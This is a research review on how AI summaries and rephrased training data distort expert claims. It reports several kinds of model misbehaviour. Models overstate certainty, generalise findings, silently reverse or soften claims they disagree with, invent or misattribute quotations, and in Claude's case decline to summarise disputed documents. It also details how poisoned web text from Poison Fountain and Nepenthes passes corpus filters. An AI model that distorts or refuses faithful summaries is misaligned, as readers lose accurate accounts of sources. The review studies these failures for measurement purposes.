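SYNTH is unusual in deliberately including expressions of uncertainty. They appear in worked examples of reasoning and are meant to teach a model to give the right century when it can't recall the exact date. These hedges reflect how well the model remembers a fact, whereas an expert's "may" reflects how strong the evidence is. A model could remember that Dr Osei studied 84 adults and still overstate what she found.

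### Why fluent text passes the filters

Rephrased data usually skips the filters that text crawled from the web must pass, because the developer has already chosen to use that data. Zhang and colleagues tested these filters on the output of tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers. Crawler tarpits generate endless mazes of pages to waste a crawler's time, and data-poisoning services supply fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. These tools don't summarise experts, but the tests show how filters treat worthless or incorrect pages.

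Early filters check what language a page is in and whether it looks like ordinary prose. FineWeb's language filter classified one page of gibberish from the tarpit Nepenthes as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. Almost all the Nepenthes pages also passed a widely used set of quality rules, because the tool recombines words from real prose and so produces a normal mixture of words and symbols. Later filters removed most of the pages.

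Removing duplicates made little difference when a tool wrote new text for each page. Deduplication eliminated only 16 of the 525 pages that Common Crawl had captured from Nepenthes and the poisoning service Poison Fountain.

Quality classifiers sometimes favoured text from the Poison Fountain service over real web pages. DCLM's classifier put 42.6 per cent of the service's text above its cut-off, but only 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the raw crawl. Another classifier, which rates educational value, scored the service's text slightly above the pages in FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the text reads like technical documentation, which looks educational whether or not it is correct.

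The table shows how much of each kind of text survived all the stages together.

| Text | FineWeb's filters | C4's filters | DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes pages stored in Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Random pages from the raw crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the random pages did, but only 28.1 per cent of those pages were in English. If the filters removed all the non-English pages, about 31 per cent of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54 per cent passed C4's. C4's filters would then have removed the faulty text at about the same rate as real English pages, and FineWeb's would have removed it at a higher rate. But FineWeb's filters removed real technical documentation at an even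 higher rate, mainly through a rule about how many words contain letters, so they were responding to the text's format rather than its mistakes.

Formatting mattered just as much for another tarpit. Zhang and colleagues recreated its page layout, filled the pages with gibberish and changed one formatting feature at a time. Between 0 and 91.9 per cent of the pages passed FineWeb's filters, depending on the formatting.

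The filters for computer code did no better at separating good from bad. The filtering procedure for StarCoder2, a programming model, kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub code. Three researchers had checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found defects in 66.5 per cent of it, compared with 65.2 per cent of the pieces that passed the filter. The test assumes that someone would first upload the code to a public site. The 93.6 per cent also can't be compared directly with the 3.0 per cent for Nepenthes, because Poison Fountain's code looks normal while Nepenthes produces incoherent prose.

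An AI summary of Dr Osei's study is more like Poison Fountain's output than like the gibberish. It is written in complete English sentences, is worded differently from other summaries, and reads like reference material. Replacing "may have" with "helps" changes none of this. Filters could still remove the summary, as they do most web pages, but not because of the overstatement.

### Errors that researchers have followed

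Researchers have traced three errors through some of the stages from publication to a model and back, though the stages they established differ from case to case.

| Stage | Nepenthes page | "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Bixonimania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone published the error | Shown | Shown | Shown; the researchers planted it |
| It entered a crawl or corpus | Shown for both | Inferred | Claimed, without a search of any corpus |
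| A model repeated it | Not tested | Shown | Shown |
| The model had learned it in training | Not tested | Shown for GPT-3 | Not established |
| It appeared in later publications | Not studied | Shown, but a model's part in this is inferred | Shown, but a model's part in this is unknown |

The Nepenthes page is the firmest evidence of entry into a corpus. Its text, which includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", comes from a Markov chain, a far simpler program than a language model that picks each word based on the few before it. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from the tarpit in 2025, 36 of them in two crawls. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb based on those two crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the pages. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second. At the estimated survival rate of 3.0 per cent, about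 one of the 36 pages should have got through, so the result fits the estimate, although a single page can't confirm it. The team didn't train a model on the page.

For "vegetative electron microscopy", the strong evidence comes from the models' output. Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the scanned papers to continue, and GPT-3 produced the phrase while older models did not. GPT-3 completed text without a search engine, so it must have learned the association in training.

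It is less certain where GPT-3 learned the phrase. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its training data, so Snoswell and colleagues compared what outsiders know about each model's data and settled on Common Crawl. GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2, and a larger model can retain rarer phrases, so the data alone may not explain the difference between them.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was in the scientific literature before GPT-3 existed. Snoswell and colleagues found it in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 and think it came from a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. It became more common in the 2020s, possibly because authors used AI to write. Paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers, could also have spread it without AI by reusing their own text. According to Retraction Watch, one of the papers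 matched a Telegram advertisement that offered authorship for sale, and investigators treat the phrase as a sign of paper mills.

The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording. Its spokesperson said a journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but the company later issued a correction. A crawler may now find both the phrase and an expert's justification of it.

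The timing is the best clue to how chatbots learned of bixonimania, an invented disease. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Osmanovic Thunström's team began posting about it in early 2024, with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server. At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up, and the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

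A few months is very little time to collect a crawl, train a model on it and release the model. Copilot also searches the web when it answers, so it probably found the posts that way. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl, but she also mentions that chatbots draw on live information, and she reports no test that would distinguish training from live search. Models released later could have learned the word in training.

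Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) then cited one of the fake bixonimania papers in a real medical journal. Their article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, reported a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. Osmanovic Thunström says that the article presented bixonimania as an emerging condition and that the citation made chatbots more likely to accept it, but she gives no measurements from before and after.

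The journal withdrew the article in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), points to three irrelevant references in the article, including one to a fictitious disease, and says that the authors disagree with the decision. It doesn't explain how the reference to the disease got into the article. A chatbot may have suggested it, or the authors may have found the fake paper in a search and cited it without reading it.

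Researchers could have separated what each chatbot learned in training from what it retrieved by asking the same questions with web search switched off. They could also have asked a model whose training data ended before 2024, which could name the disease only if it found the name online or in the question.

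## Do AI summaries preserve how broad and how certain an expert's claim was?

AI summaries often don't preserve how broad or how certain a claim was. Most models tested broaden scientific claims more often than they narrow them, and most raise a claim's certainty more often than they lower it. The rates vary widely with the model, the task and how large a change must be for researchers to count it.

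A summary can change how broad a claim is without changing how certain it is, and vice versa. "The compound may help people fall asleep" keeps Dr Osei's "may" but omits that her study was of 84 adults with mild insomnia. "The compound helped 84 adults with mild insomnia fall asleep faster" includes that detail but states the result as certain. A summary can therefore pass a check for one kind of change and still contain the other.

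### From 84 adults to people in general

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two coders labelled a text's conclusions "generalised" if they had at least one of three features:

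- **A generic statement.** The text makes a claim about a whole category without any quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **The present tense.** "Coffee did not increase" describes the people in a study, while "coffee does not increase" describes people in general.
- **A recommendation.** The text says what doctors or officials should do, where a purely descriptive text would only report a result.

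A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and largely agreed with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 abstracts had one, first when the model was asked only for a summary and then when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

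| Model | Plain request | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

In the study, the odds of generalising were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3's summaries as for the abstracts. The table shows that the share of its summaries that generalised was about four and a half times the share of abstracts that did. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was twice that of the abstracts (*p* = 0.064).

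Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model compared except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request may backfire in the same way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they haven't tested this.

Some changes were serious. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also gave most of the details of their treatment. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Other changes were slight. In a sentence about weight-loss surgery, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept the restriction to adults with obesity. Both count as generalisations in the coding, and the researchers didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim.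 The percentages therefore measure departures from the source, and only some of them would mislead a doctor.

Many of the generalised summaries still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". In the Osei example, "the compound may help people fall asleep" would count as generalised even though its certainty hasn't changed.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in generic, past-tense or hedged form in *Generics in science communication*. Laypeople rated the generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist who writes "the compound helps people sleep" may expect readers to infer the claim's limits, but lay readers and models can't be relied on to do so.

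The ten models in the 2025 study are no longer current, but the summaries that people published with them may still be online.

### How to measure a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied what happens to certainty when a model rewrites a text that it should keep the same in meaning. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

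δ = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(original text).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewritten texts for which δ isn't zero. It counts both increases and decreases in certainty, and it doesn't measure whether the claim is true.

In practice the team never calculated *c*. Existing tools that score one text at a time gave nearly everything a high score, so they missed small differences. The team instead had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, with neither labelled as the original. It chose one of five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two judgements favoured the same text but differed in strength, the team used the weaker one. If they favoured different texts, the team counted a tie.

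To check GPT-5.4 mini's judgements, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They often disagreed with one another about whether a small rewording had changed a claim's certainty (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The model's judgements matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, which supports using it in place of a single human judge.

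### How often certainty changes

Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
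|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it, in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4 nano increased and reduced certainty about equally often on science, but increased it three times as often as it reduced it on X-ray sentences. Llama was also balanced on science, but reduced certainty more often than it increased it on X-ray sentences. In one typical increase, Gemini changed a paper's claim that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time to "is" strongest.

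Most of the changes were slight. When the team counted only pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4 and 16 per cent. An older scoring tool put them at 29 to 42 per cent. The 75 per cent figure therefore measures how often a model changes a claim's strength at all, and the 4 to 16 per cent range is more relevant to obvious overstatement. Four of the five models still clearly strengthened claims more often than they clearly weakened them.

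Every model except GPT-5.4 nano increased the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the scientific sentences that expressed the least certainty. Dr Osei's "may" puts her claim in this group, so models are more likely to overstate its certainty than the averages suggest.

Larger models also altered the certainty of findings, but some understated it more often than they overstated it. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 altered the certainty of 55.7 per cent, against 74.8 per cent for the smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 altered 46.1 per cent, slightly more than its smallest version, making 31 per cent less certain than the source and 15.1 per cent more certain. Most of the models tested tended to overstate certainty.

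These tests used single sentences, while a published summary usually condenses a whole paper. The team also had the five smaller models paraphrase 500 abstracts and summarise each in one sentence. Between 15 and 25 per cent of the claims that could be matched with the original changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This test is closer to the summaries that end up on the web, but the researchers haven't checked its scoring against human judgements as thoroughly as they did for the single-sentence tests.

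### Medical notes and spoken advice

The low rates for X-ray sentences are only limited reassurance, because many of those sentences just describe what is visible and express no doubt that a summary could lose. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 9,184 phrases that mark how certain a doctor is, such as "no evidence of", "likely" and "cannot exclude", from 1,200 clinical documents. They had three models summarise the documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models often kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and turned about two in five of the marked findings into definite statements. Reviewers checked a sample of the benchmark's labels and found 82 per cent correct, so labelling mistakes may account for some of the apparent failures.

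Experts also hedge differently when they speak. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that when a model summarised transcripts of Japanese medical videos, conversational hedges became rarer and formal ones slightly more common, with fewer hedges overall. If Dr Osei told an interviewer "I sort of suspect it helps", a summary might drop the hesitation as speaking style, and nobody could recover it from her paper because she never wrote it there.

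### Repeated paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues also had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, producing five successive versions, and compared each version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. For X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five, while decreases hardly grew.

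One sentence about fluid around the lungs began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions". In a later version the effusions "may be present", and in a still later one they "are present". Each step is small enough to look like ordinary rewording.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so repeated paraphrasing had more of them to remove. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two sets of sentences differ in many other ways, and the researchers don't treat this explanation as established.

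### Are models worse than people?

People inflate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research showing that around 30 per cent of scientific findings are inflated in press releases, news and social media. They ran their own judge on human-written news reports of the same 397 findings, and it detected a change of certainty, in either direction, in 23.9 per cent of them, compared with 44 to 75 per cent for the five models.

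This suggests that the models were worse, but the comparison isn't controlled, because nobody gave people and models the same sentences and instructions. The journalists wrote full stories for real readers, and may have drawn on an interview or the whole paper. The models received a single sentence and an instruction to write like a journalist.

Peters and Chin-Yee made a closer comparison using *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service in which medical specialists summarise new studies for other doctors. Its summaries of 100 articles were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. But the specialists set a high standard, and a university press office, which has more reason to exaggerate,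 might have done no better than the models.

Models may be no more biased than journalists and simply write far more, but their error rate would still affect how much of a corpus overstates a claim. Suppose a corpus contains Dr Osei's paper and nine summaries by people, 30 per cent of which overstate her claim, so that on average 27 per cent of the ten pages overstate it. Adding 90 AI summaries with the same error rate raises this figure to only about 30 per cent. If half of the AI summaries overstate the claim, which is close to the rate of increases for Claude Haiku and Gemini in the news test, the figure rises to 48 per cent.

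Volume matters more for findings that nobody would otherwise have written about. Journalists ignore most small studies, and a study of 84 adults might well be one of them. If the paper stood alone in the corpus, every page about it would contain the "may". Nine AI summaries with an error rate of 30 per cent, no worse than people's, would take the overstated share from zero to 27 per cent. (The calculation treats all pages as equally influential, which they may not be.)

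### When a model disagrees with its source

Models sometimes make the opposite error and weaken a claim that the source presents as proven. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of reports from large research institutions. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the main claim. In one pair, one document said that mRNA vaccines don't alter a person's DNA, and the other said that Covid-19 vaccines alter it permanently. The researchers had models summarise both documents, and a judge model checked whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary that stated the source's claim and then added a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.

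Models from every family were less faithful when reporting claims they disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0 per cent of the documents it agreed with and 66.7 per cent of the others. For GPT-4o the figures were 99.1 and 78.6 per cent, and for DeepSeek-V3 they were 99.0 and 83.2 per cent.

Some of the failed summaries changed "confirmed" to "claims" or inserted words such as "falsely". Others reversed the claim without telling the reader. One version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did this to 46.9 per cent of the disputed documents on safety and social bias. Claude more often declined to summarise such documents, which counts as a failure here but puts no distorted text on the web.

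Outright reversals almost disappeared when the team switched to 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Seven models still misreported 37 to 46 per cent of the posts when asked for a plain summary, mostly by softening their claims.

Softening a false claim about vaccines misrepresents the source, but it may do more good than harm to a later model's beliefs about the world. The danger is greater when an expert correctly contradicts older knowledge, because a model trained before the discovery may soften that claim too. The study didn't test this directly, as its disputed claims were mainly false or prejudiced.

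Dr Osei's claim probably wouldn't trigger this reaction. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no difference between the paired documents on contested questions where the models didn't strongly favour one answer, such as the nature of dark matter. A model is unlikely to strongly favour one answer about a new sleeping compound, so its summary is more likely to drop her "may" than to add more hedges.

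### Fewer hedges in scientific abstracts

If models strip hedges, scientific writing might contain fewer of them now than before ChatGPT's release. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) counted words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggest" in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. The rate fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 per 1,000 words in papers submitted before the release to 1.45 in later ones. With an average abstract length of 177 words, that is a fall from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

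The frequency of words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed. Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research culture would have made these words more common as well, so AI editing better explains the pattern. This argument is weak because authors competing for places at a conference could cut their hedges without using words like "prove" more often.

The study also compares only two periods, and papers on language models became far more common between them. A paper reporting benchmark scores may need fewer hedges than one on theory. The researchers checked that the fall appeared within two individual conferences, but they didn't adjust for topic or paper length, or compare abstracts that show signs of AI writing with others from the same year. The fall is therefore real in these conferences, but its cause is uncertain.

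If AI editing is responsible, none of the other tests would detect the problem, because they all compare a summary with its source. When a model removes the "may" from an expert's draft and the expert approves the result, the published paper itself overstates the claim, and an accurate summary will repeat the overstatement.

### Why models do this

Researchers have tested some of the possible causes of rising certainty, and have only indirect evidence for others.

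| Possible cause | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter text has less room for hedges | Yes | Explains part of it. Shorter rewrites gained certainty more often, but so did about half of several models' news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original length |
| News style favours bold claims | Partly | All five models changed certainty more often in news rewriting, but they also did so in plain paraphrases |
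| The model already believes the claim | Yes | No meaningful correlation between a model's view of a finding and the change in certainty |
| Random choice of words | Yes | Not the cause. Changes became more common when models always chose the most probable next token |
| Training rewards decisive answers | Not for rewriting | Evidence comes from question answering |
| Models treat generic statements as stronger | Only indirectly | Two models rated such statements highly, but nobody has linked the ratings to their summaries |

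The result on prior belief seems to conflict with the softening that Zahraei and colleagues found, probably because the two teams used very different claims. Belem and colleagues used ordinary research findings, which a model would seldom have strong grounds to reject, while many of the disputed claims in Zahraei and colleagues' study were plainly false.

Neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Belem and colleagues tested the explanation they take most seriously, which is that models are trained to give decisive answers. After pretraining, developers adjust a model using ratings of its answers, and people may rate answers higher when they sound sure. Belem and colleagues cite research in which a preference for confident wording in question answering appeared after this stage. To show that the same thing happens in summaries, researchers would need to have a model summarize the same texts before and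 after the adjustment.

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether training causes softening. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, the gap between agreed and disputed documents grew from 6.3 to 26.1 percentage points after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the team changed the pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed documents were the preferred ones, the gap in their own version of the model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Training therefore causes at least part of the softening. No one has yet done the equivalent experiment on certainty inflation.

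### Can better instructions fix it?

Belem and colleagues added instructions to their requests for scientific rewrites, first to preserve the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally to keep the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that changed in certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent, and the share of news rewrites that did so fell from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent.

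Only the third instruction corrected the models' tendency to make claims more certain. It brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, so the errors would nearly cancel out in an average over many summaries. But they don't cancel out for a single claim, and about one paraphrase in five was still more certain than its source.

Instructions meant to make models more faithful can also introduce new distortions. Zahraei and colleagues told fifteen models to report the source without adding opinions. Most became more faithful, but five got worse or did not improve. Without this instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often stated a disputed claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer, and the model began to distort the claim instead.

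A setting that helps preserve how broad a claim was may not preserve how certain it was. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, which makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible, because it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent compared with a temperature of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a developer who lowered the temperature to keep a summary's claim limited to Dr Osei's 84 adults might make the summary more likely to drop her "may".

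The prompts that Niklaus and colleagues compared for rewriting web pages resemble, at best, the first two instructions that Belem and colleagues tried. Those instructions made changes in certainty less frequent, but increases were still more common than decreases.

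## Do AI summaries preserve who said what, and who disagreed?

AI tools sometimes present one person's opinion as fact, credit it to someone else, or leave out the people who disagree. Journalists have counted missing and wrong sources in thousands of answers. There is much less evidence on whether AI tools omit disagreement, and it comes from a few small or indirect tests.

### Why the speaker matters

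"Dr Osei thinks the compound helps people fall asleep" is true if she thinks so, even if the compound does nothing. A summary that drops her name and says "The compound helps people fall asleep" makes a different claim, which is true only if the compound works. Her study may not support that claim.

Dropping the attribution can make a claim sound more certain even when no hedge is removed. The sentence about what Dr Osei thinks contains no hedge such as "may", so a tool that counted hedges would not flag the shorter version. Readers who have her name can also look up her field, her funding and whether she has since changed her mind, which they can't do if the summary says only "experts".

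### From opinion to fact

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three AI tools on the kind of document collection a reporter might build: 300 documents, almost all news articles and legal papers, about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked five questions, ranging from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a request for testimony and page numbers from one court case. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except with ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

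One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found that 12 contained at least one hallucination, such as a claim the documents didn't support. ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40 per cent of their answers, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the uploaded documents, did so in 13 per cent. With so few answers, this is weak evidence that NotebookLM is better. If all three tools were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

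The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added unsupported interpretation or showed what Hagar and colleagues call "attribution drift from opinion to statement". They presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers, and asserted the worries of a person quoted in a news article without attributing them. Some answers used phrases such as "is seen as" without identifying who held the view.

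Attribution drift also appeared in NotebookLM's answers, despite its citations. A citation shows which document a sentence came from, but the document may quote several people who disagree, and the citation doesn't show which of them held the view.

The researchers didn't count attribution drift separately, so the 30 per cent covers every kind of hallucination. They call their findings directional because they studied one topic and a small sample.

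### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a far larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main percentages come from 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, which the broadcasters asked the assistants in May and June 2025. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

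An issue counted as significant if it had a material effect on the answer, such as an inaccuracy that could mislead a reader. At least one significant issue appeared in 45 per cent of answers, and 81 per cent had at least one issue, significant or minor.

| Type of issue | What counted | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | No direct source, a source that didn't support the claim, or a statement about sources that was wrong or impossible to check | 31% |
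| Accuracy | Wrong facts or wrong quotations | 20% |
| Context | Missing facts or viewpoints that a non-expert would need | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | An opinion presented as fact or credited to the wrong person | 6% |
| Editorialising | A judgement added by the assistant that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's material |

The 31 per cent for sourcing is a poor measure of attribution loss. An answer that correctly credited Dr Osei but gave no link would count as a failure. Gemini also raised the overall figure, with significant sourcing issues in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with about 18 per cent for the other three assistants together. This was partly because 42 per cent of Gemini's answers linked to no specific page.

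The 6 per cent rate for confusing opinion with fact is a closer measure of lost attribution. In one case, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's view from an interview. But the 6 per cent is an average that includes questions involving little opinion, such as where Elon Musk is from. Excluding sourcing problems, 14 per cent of answers to that question had a significant issue, compared with 40 per cent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The rate for disputed expert claims may therefore be well above 6 per cent.

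The assistants were answering news questions and had to find their own sources, so some errors came from bad or outdated pages and would not arise when summarising a supplied paper. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have encouraged the assistants to credit the broadcaster with things it hadn't said. The judges worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 per cent between broadcasters, which differences in language or in the judges' strictness could explain.

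The assistants may already have been improving. In the BBC's own part of the study, significant issues of any kind fell from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. However, the two rounds used different questions and partly different versions of the products. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU doesn't appear to have published a repeat, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 2025 figures, so there is no comparable figure for the assistants people use now.

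### Invented and altered quotations

An AI assistant can name the right speaker and still misquote them. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant issue with the accuracy of the quotation. The rate was 20 per cent for Gemini, about 11 per cent for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and 4 per cent for Copilot.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) separates quotations that an assistant made up from those it altered. Perplexity did both when asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. It produced quotations attributed to a trade union and the city council that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. It also changed the union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions", inside quotation marks.

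That alteration mostly affects tone, but others change the meaning. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version says that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a judgment on Türkiye.

ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the mistake probably came from those reports, which would mean that a loose paraphrase had become a direct quotation.

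An invented quotation is easier to check than a dropped name, because anyone with the original text can search for the quoted words. A remark from an unrecorded talk can't be checked this way. A reader who saw "The compound works" quoted and attributed to Dr Osei would have good reason to think she had said exactly that.

### The right words from the wrong person

Assistants also attributed accurate quotes to the wrong speaker. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the phrase to President Zelensky, even though the page it cited correctly attributed it to Svyrydenko.

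AI assistants sometimes credited experts' claims to the broadcaster that had interviewed or quoted them. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and forest fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, when it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini described the low risk from bird flu as the "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities", which wrongly implies that the BBC is a health authority. The request to use the broadcaster's sources may have contributed to both errors. A summary of a newspaper interview with Dr Osei could likewise credit her claim to the newspaper.

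### Whose names survive

Models attribute quotations more reliably for some groups of speakers than for others. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of quotations. It matched quoted authors of different races and genders by fame, measured by the number of Google results for each name.

Given only a quotation and asked who wrote it, the best models were right about 25 to 27 per cent of the time on the set balanced by race and gender. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Accuracy also rose with the fame of the person quoted.

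The team then asked the model for a one-sentence summary of the context in which each quotation was written, without mentioning the author. In one version, the model had to recall the author's name unaided. In the other, the prompt included the quotation with that name, among four similar examples.

| Model and author group | No name supplied: answer named nobody | Name supplied: answer didn't give the right name |
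|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, White men | 47.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1, Black women | 63.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, White men | 29.1% | 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Black women | 42.1% | 25.6% |

Summarising a paper is more like the version of the test that supplied the author's name. In that version, GPT-5.1 nearly always gave the right name and treated the groups almost alike, while Llama 4 Maverick left out or misnamed a quarter of the Black women. The test was still easier than real summarising because the name was next to the quotation, while in an interview or a long article it may be several paragraphs away.

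The quotations were also general ones, not expert claims. Google results are only a rough measure of how often a person's words appear in training data. There is less evidence on scholarship, though Berman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models choosing references for a text preferred those whose authors had male names.

### How disagreement disappears

An AI summary can turn "Dr Osei argues that the compound helps" into "experts agree that the compound helps" through small changes of wording. Dropping her name gives "an expert argues". Making the noun plural adds experts who may not exist, and replacing "argue" with "agree" adds a consensus that nobody reported. Gemini did something similar in the EBU study when it attributed a claim about climate change to "many experts" but named only a few organisations. No one appears to have published a count of how often AI summaries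 turn one expert's view into a consensus.

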